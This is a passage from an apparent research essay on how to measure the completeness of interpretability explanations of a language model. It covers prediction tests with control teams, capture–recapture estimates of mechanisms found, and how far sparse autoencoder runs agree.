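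The proposal reports two early baselines on a single model, for a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe of the model's activations was right in 58% of cases, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right in 69%. The competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, gives a submission deadline of 25 October 2026, and Štefánik and his co-organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December.

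Even an excellent winning score might be weak evidence of how well researchers understand the models. The rules allow entries to use any signal, including token probabilities, so a team could win with a better measure of confidence and no explanation. The test is also fairly small. If the cases were independent, an entry that was right in 69% of 240 cases would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The real margin will probably be wider because several cases share each problem.

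### People with and without the explanation

The comparison with a second team in the question about model M is essential, but it doesn't rule out every way an explanation can help for the wrong reason.

Hong and Roth (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using a language model instead of human predictors. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, the predictor saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The explanations came from the models' own reasoning or from an analysis of which parts of the passage mattered most, not from circuits. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and naming the most influential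 word hardly helped.

Much of this improvement wasn't specific to the model being explained. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised correct predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and about the other models by an average of 18.2. The reasoning contained information about the passage, for instance that the passage didn't answer the question, and any competent model would respond to that. Only about six of the 24 points seem specific to Llama. An organiser can control for this by adding a third team that receives explanations of a different model, and crediting the explanations of M only with the advantage they give over that team.

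She also has to allow for luck. Suppose the explanations are worthless, and each team names the new word correctly on 20% of prompts, independently of the other. The first team will be right and the second wrong on

0.20 × 0.80 = 16%

of the prompts, which is more than the panel's median of 13%. The second team will be right and the first wrong equally often, so the organiser should record both figures and subtract one from the other. Giving the two teams equally skilled members matters for the same reason.

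With these precautions, prediction is the most direct test of what share of the network's behaviours an explanation accounts for. It can also show whether the explanation covers what a weaker model couldn't do, if the network and the weaker model behave differently on the prompts used. It can't test what share of components has been labelled or how much activation variance has been reconstructed, because a team can predict well from a few useful clues while ignoring most of the network.

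### Counting what two teams both find

Researchers can count the mechanisms they have found in a network, but sometimes they can't calculate what fraction of the total these make up because they don't know how many they have missed. Ecologists have the same problem when counting fish in a lake, as do software engineers when estimating how many faults code reviewers have overlooked. Both use capture–recapture, which estimates the total from how often independent searches find the same things.

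Suppose two teams study model M without contact. The first finds 60 mechanisms and the second finds 50, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the mechanisms, the first team found 40% of those too, and the total is

60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The teams found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different mechanisms between them, which is 60% of the estimated total of 150. With counts this small, chance alone makes that total uncertain by about 40 either way, so the share found could plausibly be from 47% to 82%.

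The bigger problem is that some mechanisms are easier to find than others. Suppose that M really has 500 mechanisms, of which 100 are easy and 400 hard, and that each team independently finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 50 + 20 = 70. They have 25 easy mechanisms and one hard one in common, so the estimated total is

70 × 70 / 26 = 188

The two teams have found 114 different mechanisms, which the formula estimates is 60% of the total, but the true share is 23%. Both teams found the same easy mechanisms, and this large overlap makes the formula underestimate how many remain. Interpretability researchers would be especially prone to this error, since most use similar tools and look first at behaviours with short, clear answers. A mechanism that no existing tool can detect does not affect the counts.

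Teams that specialise create the opposite error. If one team studies factual recall and finds 60 mechanisms, the other studies reasoning and finds 50, and they have only five in common, the formula gives a total of 600 and a share found of 17.5%. The organiser should therefore assign both teams the same randomly chosen behaviours but have them use different methods.

More teams help to correct for unequal difficulty. A formula from ecology gives a minimum for the number missed,

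((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where t is the number of teams, f₁ the number of mechanisms that exactly one team found, and f₂ the number that exactly two teams found. If five teams find 180 mechanisms between them, 100 of which only one team found and 40 of which exactly two found, they have probably missed at least

0.8 × 100² / (2 × 40) = 100

The share found is then at most about 180 / 280 = 64%. This upper bound still assumes that the teams work independently. Shared habits would make it too low or too high.

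A judge also has to decide when two teams have found the same mechanism. In the first example, a lenient judge might match 30 mechanisms instead of 20, which would put the share found at 80%, while a strict judge might match only 10, which would put it at 33%. The organiser can reduce the judge's influence by fixing the matching rule beforehand. For example, the rule could be that two mechanisms match if they involve mostly the same components and predict the same results for a set of interventions.

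### When sparse autoencoders disagree

Sparse autoencoders make the method easy to try, because researchers can train the same design twice from different random starting points and treat the two runs as the teams. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Under the capture–recapture formula, the share of one run's features that recur in a second run equals the share of all features that a single run has found. Delisle and Tan's results, before their correction for extremely large activations, would put that share at 46% based on randomly chosen features and 6% based on the most important ones.

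The figure could be this low even if most features have been found. The two runs may have divided the same activity into features differently, and so share few features even though both describe the same part of the network. Capture–recapture assumes a fixed set of things to find, such as a population of fish, and features may not form a fixed set.

High agreement, such as Delisle and Tan achieved after their correction, can also mislead. Two runs with the same design and training data tend to miss the same things, probably including the part of the error that Engels and colleagues could not reduce with larger dictionaries.

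An organiser can test the formula before relying on it, using artificial data with known features, as Korznikov and colleagues did. If two runs happened to recover the same 9% of the features, the formula would imply that they had found all of them. To see how large this error usually is, the organiser can train each design several times and compare the estimated total with the real one.

Overlap between the teams' findings can test an estimate of the share of mechanisms or features found when nobody has a complete list. It can't test an estimate of the share of loss or everyday behaviour explained, because a mechanism that M uses constantly counts the same as one it uses once a year. Overlap also doesn't show that the teams are right, since two teams can make the same mistake. The organiser should therefore count only mechanisms whose explanations have already predicted the result of an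 intervention on M.
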